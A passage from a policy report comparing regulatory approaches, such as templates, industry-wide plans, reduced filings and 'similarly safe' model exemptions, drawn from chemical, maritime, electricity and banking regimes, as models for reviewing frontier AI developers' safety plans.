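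Experience elsewhere gives some reason to worry about relying on signatures. Mitch and colleagues describe how the Department of Defense let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place, and some lacked multifactor authentication, a basic protection for user accounts. The department now requires many contractors to have an independent assessment before they win a contract. The threat of a perjury charge might make people more careful than an ordinary attestation, but the chemical programme had too few users to test this.

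### Two users out of 2,496

By April 2017, 2 of the 2,496 eligible sites had used the template. Both were small operations that stored a single listed chemical and had no staff with much chemical security experience, so they were the kind of user Congress had in mind. Officials at both said the list helped them quickly work out what they had to do.

GAO collected explanations for the low uptake from the department and 11 industry organisations. The 11 weren't a representative sample, so the counts below show only which complaints were common among them.

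The department thought timing might be the main reason. When the template opened, it had already approved plans from about 61 percent of the roughly 2,400 eligible sites, and many others had filed one, so they had little to gain by starting again. In June 2016 only 49 of 2,244 eligible sites had filed nothing. If all 49 had chosen the template, it would still have covered only about 2 percent of eligible sites. But timing can't explain the choices of sites that entered the programme later, and GAO gives no count of those sites.

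Six of the 11 organisations thought the rigid measures had probably deterred some sites, and five said some or most of the measures were too strict for lower-risk sites. Two considered the measures fair. Four thought clear instructions could attract small sites, as happened in the two known cases.

Some sites also wanted the inspection, which the template removed. They had told the department that the visit gave them useful information about their own security. This fits what Mitch and colleagues found in other regimes, where auditors often act partly as consultants and help a company work out how a general requirement applies to it. A small company with no security expert may value that advice more than a quick acceptance letter.

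The perjury statement may have put off others, although both users said it did not concern them. The single attempt probably also made the template less attractive, although GAO doesn't list it among the reasons. In autumn 2016, the department made the standard form shorter and easier to fill in, which reduced the template's advantage.

The template had too few users for anyone to tell whether it made sites more or less secure. When the department reported to Congress in August 2016, the template had one user. A second site joined later, but one of the two left the programme because the department no longer considered it high-risk, and the other was still waiting for its first compliance inspection in mid-2017. Even two clean inspections would have been weak evidence, because if 78 percent of template sites were failing to carry out their plans, two sites picked at random would still both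 pass about 5 percent of the time.

The department argued that publishing the guidance probably improved security, because any site could consult it when writing a standard plan. That is plausible, but nobody measured this effect either.

Uptake after April 2017 is unclear. CISA was still offering the template in November 2019, but its fact sheet does not give the number of users. The department had spent what it called significant resources creating the scheme but had not tracked the hours, so the cost per user is also unknown, though it must have been high.

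### A template for small oil stores

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a simpler template for small sites that store oil. Its spill-prevention rule normally requires a plan that a professional engineer has certified. The owner of a "Tier I" site can instead fill in the agency's template and certify it personally. (Tier I is the lowest-risk class here, whereas tier 1 was the highest in the chemical programme.)

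Under the rule's long-standing limits, a Tier I site can have no more than 10,000 gallons of aboveground oil storage capacity, with no single container larger than 5,000 gallons. In the previous three years, it also can't have had a spill into water of more than 1,000 gallons, or two spills of more than 42 gallons each within 12 months. These figures are worth checking against the current regulation.

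Owners can read a tank's size off its label, so they can tell whether their site qualifies without waiting for an official to score its risk. The spill test also takes into account the site's own behaviour, which the chemical template did not. An AI regulator could likewise withdraw a template from any developer that has had a serious incident. It is uncertain how many oil sites use the template or how well they follow it, so the scheme is more useful as a design example than as proof that templates work.

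### Prescriptive and outcome-based standards

The chemical template replaced performance standards with fixed rules. Mitch and colleagues call performance standards "outcome-based" and fixed rules "prescriptive", and compare the two across the seven American security regimes they study.

A security manager said that the prescriptive rules for protecting classified information were easier to comply with because they left little room for doubt. Payment-card rules can also be detailed, because shops, payment processors and banks all handle much the same kind of data. They still let a company use a different measure if it can show that the measure achieves the same objective, much as the chemical template allows deviations.

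The usual complaint about prescriptive rules is that companies tick the boxes and stop thinking about security. Such rules can also be unsuitable for a particular site. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals for research. Fencing a large part of an open campus would be a poor way to protect the building, and controls on its doors would probably protect it better. An outcome-based standard lets the university use door controls instead of a fence.

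That freedom requires more skill from both the company and the regulator. Small health care providers had trouble completing the risk assessments that American health privacy law requires because they lacked the expertise. The regulator needs people who can judge each company's choices, and two auditors may disagree about what is sufficient. The same shortage of experts makes full review of AI plans difficult.

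Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which kind of standard produces better security, because companies publish too little about how secure they are. Their comparison is therefore good evidence about cost and ease of checking, but weak evidence about safety. It also suggests that a regulator can mix approaches within one plan. Several of the regimes do this, for instance by setting fixed rules for access controls while giving companies more freedom in how they deal with threats from their own staff.

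### METR's template for an AI plan

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is the closest thing to a template for frontier developers. Anyone may copy this sample plan, which is written for an imaginary company and based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. The November 2025 version also draws on California's SB 53 and marks which passages come from which law.

METR's draft isn't a template plan in the chemical programme's sense, because METR can't promise that a regulator will accept a plan copied from it. METR also says it does not believe the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels.

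Some of the text is nearly ready to use. METR's August 2025 version includes a full timetable for reporting serious incidents. The company reports a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and other serious harm within 15. It sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The draft also divides responsibility for risk among four roles (oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance), with brackets where the company fills in the people or committees. The company keeps records about a model for at least 10 years.

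The company has to fill in other parts of the sample. There is an ellipsis where it is supposed to define a measurable risk tier for harmful manipulation, and there are blank spaces for its estimate of when its models will reach the next tier. The company also has to describe its security goal and its specific protections at each tier.

METR's cyberattack tier begins when a model can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR cautions that the safeguards it lists for each tier may not be sufficient, and that scores on standard tests do not clearly indicate a model's ability to cause real-world harm.

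For biological and chemical weapons, METR partly avoids the measurement problem by naming three models whose developers had already adopted precautions because the models might have reached a similar level. METR presumes that a new model that performs about as well on the relevant tests has also reached the tier, unless better evidence shows otherwise. A regulator could use that rule in a template, since comparing scores is much easier than deciding what counts as dangerous. But any mistakes the three developers made would carry over into the template.

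METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is closer to a lower-tier template. It is a sample policy that lets developers behind the frontier start with tests that need few resources. METR's *Published company policies* describes both drafts as illustrative, not as recommendations.

### Which parts of an AI plan a template can fix

A template can specify an entry in advance when officials already know what would be good enough and can check it without much judgment. The parts of an AI plan divide roughly as follows under this test.

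| Part of the plan | Can a template fix it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Yes | The law can set a deadline, and dates show whether the company met it |
| Named responsibilities | Yes | The company has either appointed someone or not |
| Access controls for model weights | Mostly | Basic controls are similar across companies, but defences against the most capable attackers are unsettled |
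| When to run tests | Mostly | A regulator can require tests at set points in training and before release |
| Which tests are sufficient | Not yet | A good score doesn't establish that a model is safe |
| Which safeguards will hold | Not yet | Attackers adapt, and testers may miss a method that works |

A template for access controls could require a company to track every copy of its weights, limit who can reach them, and use multifactor authentication. Officials would still have to inspect, given what auditors found at the defence contractors. The template would help much less against a hostile government. METR uses a scale of security levels from RAND, the research institute where Mitch and colleagues work, and notes that nobody has yet developed the measures for the scale's upper levels.

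Companies also disagree about tests. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. A template based on their approach would be easy for officials to check, but it is uncertain how the scores relate to harm.

The difference is clearer in a sample entry. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer whose model is highly capable at cyberattack, might file this:

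> Entry 1. Incident reporting
>
> ☐ We will report a serious cybersecurity breach involving our model, including theft of its weights, within 5 days of learning of it.
>
> Person responsible: Head of Security. Deputy: Head of Legal.
>
> ☐ We depart from this measure. Our alternative, and why it is at least as good: ________
>
> Entry 2. Safeguards against cyberattack
>
> Our filters prevent the model from giving serious help with an attack.
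>
> How we tested the filters, and who tried to defeat them: ________
>
> What result would have made us delay release: ________
>
> Why we think real attackers will do no better than our testers: ________

An official can check the first entry in a few minutes and compare it with the dates of any later incidents. Checking the second requires an expert to read the answers and probably to attack the filters too.

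If a regulator turned the second entry into a tick-box, such as "Experts spent at least 1,000 hours trying to defeat our filters," Larkspur could tick it truthfully and still have filters that fail. The testers may have been unskilled, or they may have spent most of the time on one kind of attack. METR's sample is better on this point because, for biological and chemical risks, it requires the company to verify that thousands of hours of testing can't find a method that defeats the safeguards across the board. This covers the result as well as the effort, but someone still has to judge whether the testers were skilled.

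The certification has the same limit. A Larkspur executive can swear that the company has appointed a Head of Security and restricted access to the weights, because the executive can check those facts. But the executive can only predict whether the filters will stop next year's attackers. A sincere but wrong prediction would not be perjury, so the signature would add little assurance.

Offering a template by tier, as the chemical programme did, would not help much with AI at present, because the three state laws require safety plans only from the largest developers and there are no lower-tier plans for a template to replace. A template for the routine parts of every plan would be more useful. It would save examiners some time, but not much, because most of the experts' work would be on the tests and safeguards that the template leaves open. If it cut each review by a fifth, the regulator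 in the earlier staffing estimate would need six teams instead of seven.

Officials had a sound basis for the chemical list, which drew partly on what they had learned from approving and inspecting standard plans at lower-risk sites, but most of the intended users had already filed by the time it was finished. An AI regulator would face the same problem with tests and safeguards, since it can't say what is sufficient until it has examined many real cases. It could standardise incident reports and named responsibilities without waiting. A delay would also matter less for AI, because developers have to report on each new model and could use the template for the next one, whereas chemical sites with approved plans had little reason to start again.

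## Industry-wide plans and plans accepted from other regimes

The chemical programme's industry-wide route, the Alternative Security Program, had hundreds of users, compared with two for its template. Sites in any tier could use it, and GAO notes that part of an outside programme could also qualify. In the main trade-body version, each site still wrote its own plan and went through the full review.

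### How the trade-body version worked

The American Chemistry Council, a trade body for chemical producers, published its version in late 2012 as an alternative to the department's online form, which broke a security plan into tick-boxes and short answers. In a 2011 council survey, high-risk sites called the form unwieldy and of limited value, according to Security Magazine. Chemical Facility Security News (2012) reported that officials had yet to authorize any site's plan from the form alone, because they had to ask for more information.

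The council supplied a blank document and guidance on filling it in. The site did the rest:

1. It answered the general questions in the department's online tool. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) points out that the council's document didn't replace these.
2. It described its own security measures in prose, using the council's headings.
3. It checked that it could answer yes to four questions. Did the plan deal with every weakness in the site's vulnerability assessment? Did it explain how the measures met the performance standards and countered the likely kinds of attack? Did it meet each standard at the level required for the site's tier? Did it include anything else the department had asked for?
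4. It uploaded the document, and officials reviewed and inspected the site as they would for a standard plan.

The department had helped to develop the format, and its analysts and inspectors sat in while at least two sites tried it out. But the department had agreed only that a properly completed document could contain the information it needed. The council took no responsibility for how anyone used the format. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Alternative security program*, the department could approve a submission in whole, in part, or subject to revisions. Tier 4 sites, but not those in higher tiers, could also use an alternative program in place of a vulnerability assessment.

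The blog expected the format to take much longer than the department's form, since writing clear prose is harder than ticking boxes. Bill Erny of the American Chemistry Council replied in a comment that companies in the pilot had saved significant time, mainly because they avoided the repetition the form required. Erny had an interest in the answer, but the uptake gives his claim some support. By 1 April 2014, 450 sites had submitted industry-wide plans, according to congressional testimony reported by Chemical Facility Security News (2014). The Department of Homeland Security (2014) counted 3,261 sites with final tiers that June, so roughly one in seven had submitted such a plan.

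It is unclear how many did so later, because GAO's figures combine industry-wide plans with standard ones. CISA's *Request to Revise and Extend the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT)* (2022) also combines them, projecting 2,328 filings a year.

The council's format had some advantages over the later template. Sites could use it while most of them were still waiting for approval, choose their own measures, and keep the inspection that some of them valued. Officials still had to review every plan, though the format may have made each one quicker to read.

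### One approval for a whole class of vessels

The US Coast Guard also uses the name Alternative Security Program, but its version does reduce the number of reviews. Under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, many vessels and port facilities need an approved security plan. A trade body can write one programme for a class of vessel or facility and send it to Coast Guard headquarters. Once the Coast Guard approves it, an operator can adopt it without submitting a separate plan. The American Waterways Operators, which represents tug and barge companies, and the Passenger Vessel Association have both had such programmes approved.

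The operator still assesses the security of its own vessel. It keeps that assessment with a copy of the programme and a signed letter certifying full compliance, and inspectors can check these documents against what they find on board. The operator must also adopt the whole programme, not just the cheap measures. Ships covered by the international security rules for ocean voyages can't use the arrangement.

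A single programme can suit river tugs as a class because they are much alike. AI models may differ in what they can do, how their developers trained them, and which safeguards work on them. Developers' methods for protecting model weights are probably more alike than their models are, so security looks like a better candidate for a single approval than capability thresholds.

### Electricity standards before and after they became law

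American electricity companies wrote their own reliability standards for nearly four decades before compliance became mandatory. They formed the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the north-east. NERC could publish standards and put pressure on companies that ignored them, but it couldn't fine those companies. After blackouts in the western states in 1996, expert panels recommended making the standards mandatory, but Congress did not act.

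On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not cut back. The company's alarm software had failed, and its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint task force of the two governments found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. Its first recommendation was to make those standards mandatory, with penalties.

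Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in 2005, and the first ones became binding in June 2007. The industry still drafts them, through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Utilities, large and small customers, and government bodies vote in separate groups, and a standard needs about two-thirds of the weighted vote. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission then approves the standard or sends it back. The commission can order NERC to address a subject, but it can't write the text itself. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and propose fines, which the commission can review.

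Making the standards mandatory did not fix their weaknesses. The first mandatory cybersecurity standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and the main protections applied only to those. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29 percent of generation owners and operators had reported at least one critical asset. NERC later replaced this discretion with fixed criteria, and a version of the standards approved in 2013 sorted systems into high, medium and low impact.

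Frontier AI developers have similar discretion in setting their own capability thresholds, and their voluntary promises have had mixed results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that 16 companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety plans, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve plans were public, so at least eight of the twenty companies had apparently not published one.

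### Sites that answered to several regulators

A plan written for one regulator may already contain much of what another wants. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) found that at least 550 of 3,300 CFATS sites, or 16 percent, also came under other federal programmes. Each of the eight of these programmes it compared with CFATS had requirements or guidance that broadly matched at least half of CFATS's 18 standards.

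Sites could reuse information they had prepared for another programme. The Department of Homeland Security had asked for comments on overlapping rules in 2014, but more than six years later its guidance still didn't specify which information sites could reuse. The agencies also hadn't worked out which sites they had in common, so the Government Accountability Office had to match names and addresses across their records.

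Letting a site reuse a document is much less risky than accepting another regulator's judgment of it. CFATS officials who read reused material could still reject it for failing their own standards. But Congress excluded some sites from CFATS, including those under the Coast Guard's programme and more than 1,600 public water and wastewater facilities. GAO found that the other programmes covering the water facilities had no equivalent to four of the CFATS standards. It recommended that the agencies study the possible gap, and the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed.

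Overlap can also help a regulator find companies that should have filed and didn't. A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, that exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people had never reported its chemicals to CFATS. Chemical Facility Security News reported that the Department of Homeland Security then planned to compare its records with the Environmental Protection Agency's lists every year. Homeland Security had much more trouble using the Labor Department's list because the databases were so different.

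AI regulators could make the same comparison. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so any company that reaches California's threshold and sells its model in Europe should already have notified the European Commission. If California could see those notifications, it would have a list of companies to ask about their training runs.

### Whether a European or federal plan would satisfy California

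California's SB 53 has no clause accepting a safety plan written for another government. A plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A developer can therefore build its California plan around the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or an industry standard, but it still has to address all ten subjects and publish the plan.

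The Act's provision on federal equivalents covers only incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it violates the California Act if it fails to follow that document. This is a sensible model for safety plans too, because the state can accept another government's rule and still penalise a company that breaks it. The legislature would have to amend the Act to extend the model to plans, and there is not yet a binding federal plan requirement to designate.

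A plan that meets the European Code's requirements for thresholds should also meet California's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes both texts. The Code requires measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California only requires a company to describe its approach to setting and assessing thresholds, so a plan with vague thresholds might meet California's requirement but not the Code's.

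A company might still avoid using the same text in California and Europe. California can penalise it for breaking its published plan, while the AI Office receives the detailed European text in confidence. If the company copied its European commitments into its California plan, it could be penalised in a second jurisdiction for breaking any of them, so its lawyers may well prefer a less detailed version there. California could avoid this by accepting the European plan only if the company also gave state officials the full text.

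State officials also couldn't rely on a European approval, because the AI Office doesn't issue one. They would receive a copy of the plan and still have to judge it themselves. If the AI Office had questioned the company about the plan, the questions and answers would probably help state officials more than the plan alone.

### How much developers' plans already agree

An industry-wide AI plan would start from a fair amount of agreement. The twelve plans that METR compared share most of their headings, and their lists of dangers overlap. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, and eleven cover cyberattack or malicious software, but only six name automated AI research.

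The plans agree less on how to measure the help a model gives, which is where a reviewer most needs agreement. In the versions METR compared, several companies set a threshold at a model that helps someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, but they measured that help against different baselines. OpenAI compared the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compared it with a world without generative AI. Meta asked whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

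Suppose a rival has already released a model that gives dangerous help with biology, and a new model gives the same help. The new model could still cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline. Under Meta's wording, its developer might argue that the new model enables nothing unique. If every company used a test like Meta's, each could point to the others' models as a reason not to add safeguards. A shared plan would have to set the baseline, and that decision might do more for safety than agreement on the other headings.

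### Who could write and run a shared plan

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate to draft an industry-wide plan. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Those six are half the companies in METR's comparison. The forum publishes technical briefs, including the one on biological thresholds discussed earlier, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It does not certify or punish its members, so its authority over them is roughly what NERC's was before 2005.

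Mitch and colleagues design a more powerful body, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization. Companies would join voluntarily but then have to follow its rules. A developer would register a model and assess its own security. An outside auditor would check the assessment, a committee would review the audit, and the organisation would list certified companies in a public registry. It would then require incident reports and regular vulnerability scans. A company that fell short would have to correct the problem or face suspension, loss of its certificate, and publicity.

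Mitch and colleagues rate this design medium-low for both security and likely compliance, but rate it well for keeping the burden low. Standards might have to be lenient to persuade companies to join, and a company that stayed out would risk little except its reputation. They also think companies might follow rules more seriously if they had helped to write them. In the payment-card industry, shops have a stronger incentive to comply because banks and card networks can penalise a shop that ignores the rules, or stop it from taking cards. Nobody has comparable power over a frontier AI developer, though large customers, insurers or cloud providers could gain some by requiring certification.

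| Arrangement | What the industry body provides | What each company still does | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFATS industry-wide plan | A format and guidance | Writes a full plan and passes review and inspection | The federal department |
| Coast Guard programme | A complete programme for one class | Assesses its own vessel or facility and certifies compliance | The Coast Guard |
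| Electricity standards | Draft standards and audits | Meets the standards and keeps evidence | NERC, overseen by the federal commission |
| Mitch and colleagues' certification | Standards and certificates | Assesses itself and passes an outside audit | The industry organisation |

The electricity arrangement seems the best fit for AI. It uses the companies' expertise but lets a public body refuse a weak standard. The commission cannot write a standard itself, however, so an industry that disliked a requirement could keep submitting inadequate drafts. An AI law could let the regulator impose a temporary standard if the industry missed a deadline.

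### The risk of a shared mistake

The usual objection to a common plan is that one flaw would affect every developer. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of setting a threshold that misses a dangerous ability. The chance that all five make the mistake is 1 in 100,000 if they set their thresholds independently, but 10 percent if they share one threshold.

But the chance that at least one developer makes the mistake is about 41 percent if they set thresholds independently and 10 percent if they share one. For a catastrophe that a single badly judged release could cause, the shared threshold is safer in this example. The objection to sharing is stronger for harms that grow with the number of unsafe models. People also discover mistakes by comparing different methods. The difference between OpenAI's baseline and Meta's is visible because the two companies wrote separate plans,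 and a bad baseline in a common plan could go unnoticed for years. A regulator could keep some of the benefit of comparison by setting a minimum and requiring companies to publish any stricter or different test they use.

A flaw is also hard to correct if nobody knows who has adopted the plan. The American Chemistry Council let anyone download its format without logging in, so it couldn't have warned users about an error. The markings described by Chemical Facility Security News (2013) indicate that the completed plans were protected security information, and the department was better placed than the council to notice a pattern across them.

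Confidentiality would limit a shared AI plan in a similar way. Competitors won't put the details of their filters, security systems or unreleased models into a document they all share. The common text would have to stay general, and each company would give the regulator the details in a private supplement. Those supplements would contain most of what an examiner needs to judge whether the safeguards work.

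### Rules written by the largest companies

The companies with the most staff to send to a drafting committee would have the most influence over a shared plan. They might set a threshold just above what their own models can do, or require tests that smaller rivals can't afford. Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI and Cohere, would have reason to worry about a plan drafted by its members. NERC's separate voting groups offer partial protection against this. An AI body could likewise give votes to smaller developers, independent researchers and customers, but the votes would help only if those groups had people who understood the tests.

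Cooperation also carries a legal risk. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among five developers to withhold any model above a certain threshold could look like one. Safety is not a dependable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. A 2004 law reduces the damages that standards bodies can face, but it doesn't cover the companies taking part.

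Agreeing on how to run a biology test is much less risky than agreeing on when to release a product. Developers would probably need a statute to authorise the second kind of agreement, or a regulator to adopt the standard and make compliance compulsory.

### What five developers would save

At the earlier estimate of six specialists working for two months per review, reviewing five separate company-wide safety plans would take 60 person-months. If the developers shared a plan, and each company's private supplement took a third as long to review as a full plan, the total would be 32. That would save the regulator 28 person-months, or a little over a year's work for two full-time specialists. The regulator would still need the 42 people in the earlier estimate to review individual models.

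A 47 percent saving is a good proportion, but with five developers it amounts to less than three full reviews. On the same assumptions, the saving for 450 chemical sites would have been 66 percent, which would have spared the department the equivalent of almost 300 full reviews. Negotiating the shared text would also take years of meetings, which the companies' safety staff would have to attend.

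The better argument for common standards is that they would let officials compare companies. If every developer used the same baseline for biological risk and definition of a serious security breach, an examiner could see which company's safeguards were weakest without reconciling five sets of terms. Developers could agree on those definitions without adopting a single industry-wide plan.

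## Shorter and less frequent filings

A regulator can also reduce the work of filing without writing a template. It can ask for less content, ask less often, or ask only for what has changed since a plan officials already reviewed. American bank regulators use all three methods. Companies still design their own plans, so they avoid the rigid measures that discouraged chemical sites from using the checkbox version. But each method depends on someone correctly judging that a company is less dangerous than others, or that nothing important has changed.

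### Resolution plans for large banks

A resolution plan, often called a living will, explains how to wind down a large bank in an orderly way without a government rescue. Congress began requiring these plans after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review them jointly. In 2019 the agencies sorted banks into three groups, and the rule still used those groups as of August 2026 (eCFR, *Resolution plan required*).

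| Group | Which banks | How often they file | What they file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biennial filers | The eight largest and most complex US banks | Every two years | A full plan, then a targeted plan, in turn |
| Triennial full filers | Other very large banks, broadly those with $250 billion or more in assets | Every three years | A full plan, then a targeted plan, in turn |
| Triennial reduced filers | Mostly foreign banks with limited US operations | Every three years | A full plan the first time, then reduced plans |

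According to the Federal Reserve (2019), a targeted plan covers capital, liquidity, how the bank would be recapitalized, material changes, and any subjects the agencies ask about. A reduced plan mainly reports material changes since the last plan and how they affect the bank's strategy. Over twelve years, one of the largest banks would file three full plans and three targeted ones. A triennial full filer would file two of each, and an established reduced filer would file four reduced plans.

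The FDIC fact sheet *Amendments to Joint Resolution Plan Rule* describes the change as reducing "frequency, not rigor". The agencies may review each plan as rigorously as before, but a triennial full filer can go six years between full plans, and a weakness outside the targeted subjects could escape review for that long.

The rule has some protection against this. A bank must notify the agencies within 45 days of a material merger or a fundamental change to its strategy, unless its next plan is almost due. The agencies can demand an update to any part of a plan within a reasonable time. They can also demand a full plan in place of a shorter one, but must give at least 12 months' notice.

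Moving up a tier can take even longer. A reduced filer that becomes a triennial full filer must submit a full plan on the first regular filing date that is at least 12 months away. If the next date is 11 months away, the bank can skip it and file three years later, almost four years after moving up, unless the agencies set an earlier date. Few AI developers will still be selling the same models after four years.

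Two smaller provisions would suit AI better. A bank can refer to text in an earlier plan if it certifies that the information is still accurate in all material respects. Triennial filers can also ask to omit some content from a full plan, but not the core subjects or anything that has changed materially. A request counts as denied unless the agencies approve it at least a year before the plan is due. Under OpenAI's proposed deadline for reviewing models, by contrast, a developer could release its model if the agency was late.

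Shorter plans have not made the reviews quick. The agencies published their response to the July 2025 plans in May 2026, about ten months later. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) shows that another group waited from October 2025 until 29 September 2026. In *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking* (2026), the FDIC and Federal Reserve confirmed that four banks had fixed weaknesses in their 2023 plans, nearly three years after the banks filed them.

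In the May letters, the agencies reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in plans from the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones. Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*, a legal commentary, calls this a marked departure, because in earlier cycles at least some of the largest banks had a shortcoming. The letters alone don't show whether the plans improved or the agencies became easier to satisfy.

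### Cutting the content further

The FDIC has a separate rule for the insured banks inside these larger groups, *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024). It requires banks with at least $100 billion in assets to file resolution plans, and those with $50 billion to $100 billion to make shorter informational filings. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) reports that the FDIC waived requirements for speculative or relatively low-value content in April 2025. In January 2026, the agency let the largest banks submit an interim supplement instead of the full filing due that July.

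In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to remove more than half of the rule's content requirements and put every covered bank on a three-year cycle. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) adds that 16 of the 48 banks now covered, those below $100 billion, would no longer file. FDIC Chairman Travis Hill objected to "lengthy narrative plans" and wanted the information his staff would use when a bank failed.

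The FDIC also planned to test how quickly a bank could load information into a virtual data room, where potential buyers would examine it if the bank suddenly failed. Replacing a written description with a test is worthwhile, because a description can't show that the bank would manage it. An AI regulator could similarly stop requiring a long description of how a developer would withdraw a dangerous model, and instead have the developer demonstrate the withdrawal on a day the regulator picks.

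### Britain's two tiers of chemical site

Under British rules on major chemical accidents, operators of lower-tier sites have to write a much shorter document than operators of upper-tier sites, and they normally keep it themselves. The tier depends on how much of a dangerous substance is present. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25.

Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities of basic details, such as the operator, substances and activities on site, and must write a major accident prevention policy. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) guide *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* says this policy will usually be short and simple. The policy states the operator's aims and summarises the operator's safety management system, referring to training records, operating procedures and other documents for detail.

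The operator of an upper-tier site must also submit a safety report. The report describes the site, the possible major accidents and how likely they are, the measures to prevent them, and the neighbours they could affect. The operator of a new site can't start construction or operation until it receives the authorities' conclusions on the report. Upper-tier operators must also write and test an emergency plan, and give the local authority the information it needs to plan for the area outside the site.

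*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) requires an operator to review its prevention policy at least every five years, or sooner if the quantity of a substance, its physical form or the process changes enough to affect the hazard. An upper-tier operator must also review its safety report every five years, or earlier if the site changes or new facts emerge. If a five-year review leads to no revision, the operator must tell the authorities, so they know the review took place.

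They receive no such notice from lower-tier sites, so they may not discover an outdated policy until an inspection. Ireland applies the same European directive but closes part of this gap. HSA's *MAPP and Safety Management*, from the Irish safety regulator, requires operators in both tiers to submit the policy and any updates.

Every operator in Britain, including those with lighter paperwork, must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. California's AI law has no equivalent duty, so a developer that doesn't have to write a safety plan is also exempt from most of the law's other safety duties.

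### Models "similarly safe or safer"

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) allows a developer that has fully assessed one model to skip some of the work on another that poses no greater risk. It defines both the model used for comparison and the model that qualifies for lighter treatment.

The older model, called a "safe reference model", must meet three conditions:

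- It went on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its report.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics". The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

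The newer model must then pass a test of its own:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario".
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks "are all lower than or equal to" the older model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It has no known differences "that could be reasonably foreseen to result in a material increase" in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

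The developer makes this judgment separately for each kind of risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty. A model might therefore qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

For a risk where the model qualifies, the developer need not hire outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer can also skip publishing a summary of the model report and filing the updated report that the Code otherwise requires every six months for a developer's most capable models. The developer still has to identify the risks, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

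The AI Office doesn't have to agree before the model goes on sale. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. (It can't simply wait if it discovers that the newer model is dangerous, since other parts of the Code require it to reduce an unacceptable risk or withdraw the model.)

The first condition for a reference model is generous, because a model released before July 2025 can qualify even if the AI Office never received a report on it. It is unclear whether a model that took the lighter route can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains may accumulate. After five releases that each score 2 percent higher than the last, the fifth would score about 10 percent above the fully assessed model. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every new model to be compared with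 a fully assessed one.

The Code also exempts a model from the commitment to protect its weights if it is less capable than a model anyone can already download. This exemption has a firmer basis, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### A cheaper model, then the same model with tools

Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, has signed the Code and completed a full assessment of its large model. The company tested and sold that model only as a chatbot, with no access to the internet and no way for customers to connect it to other software. It now wants to release Larkspur Mini, a smaller chatbot at half the price. Three months later it wants to let Mini browse websites, log in to accounts and run code. For cyberattack, the comparison with the large chatbot looks like this:

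| Condition | Mini as a chatbot | Mini with internet tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No materially different scenario | Met: a person must still carry out any attack | Not met: the model could carry out the attack itself |
| Benchmark scores no higher | Met: 48, against 61 for the large model | Unknown until Larkspur tests it with the tools |
| No known difference that materially raises the risk | Met, if the lower price doesn't matter | Not met: the new access is such a difference |

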